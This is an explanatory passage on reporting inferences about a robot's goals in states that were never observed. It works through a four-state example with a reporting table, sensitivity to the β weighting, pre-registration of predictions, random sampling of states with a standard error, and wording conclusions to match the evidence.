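Anyone who publishes an inference about unvisited states should include enough information for others to check it. Suppose the engineers compare explanations A and B in the four-state example. They have watched the real robot in the states worth 0, 1 and 2, but the state worth 3 is at the top of a staircase, so they tested it only in a simulator. Their report could contain the following:

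| What to state | In this example |
|---|---|
| Base measure μ | Equal for all four states |
| β and the scale of the values | β = 1, with values from 0 to 3 |
| Main result | B leads by 64% to 36% |
| Results under other weights | A leads by 75% to 25% with equal weights, and the lead changes at a β of about 0.61 |
| Effective number of states | 2.1 out of 4 |
| Basis of each score | A's score comes from observed actions, and B's comes entirely from the simulator |

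The last row shows that B is ahead in the main result only because of a state in which nobody has seen the real robot act. If the simulator is wrong about that state, B's score could fall to zero.

The engineers should also justify the base measure, name the rationality model and the discount factor, and explain where the values came from. If they calculated the values from one candidate goal, they need to show the results with values calculated from the other candidates too.

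It also helps to fix the weights and write down each candidate's predictions before running the test. Otherwise, the engineers could try several values of β and publish the one that favours the explanation they like. If there are too many states to test, they can sample states at random in proportion to their weights and query the robot in each sampled state. The share of a candidate's predictions that are correct estimates its weighted score. With 100 independent draws and a true score of 64%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

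The wording of the conclusion should match the evidence. "The robot drove to the dock in 19 of 20 trials in the eleventh room" describes what the engineers saw. "It would do the same in other rooms with dark corners" is a prediction that others can test. "It wants to charge" also depends on an assumption about how the robot plans, and the report should include that assumption.
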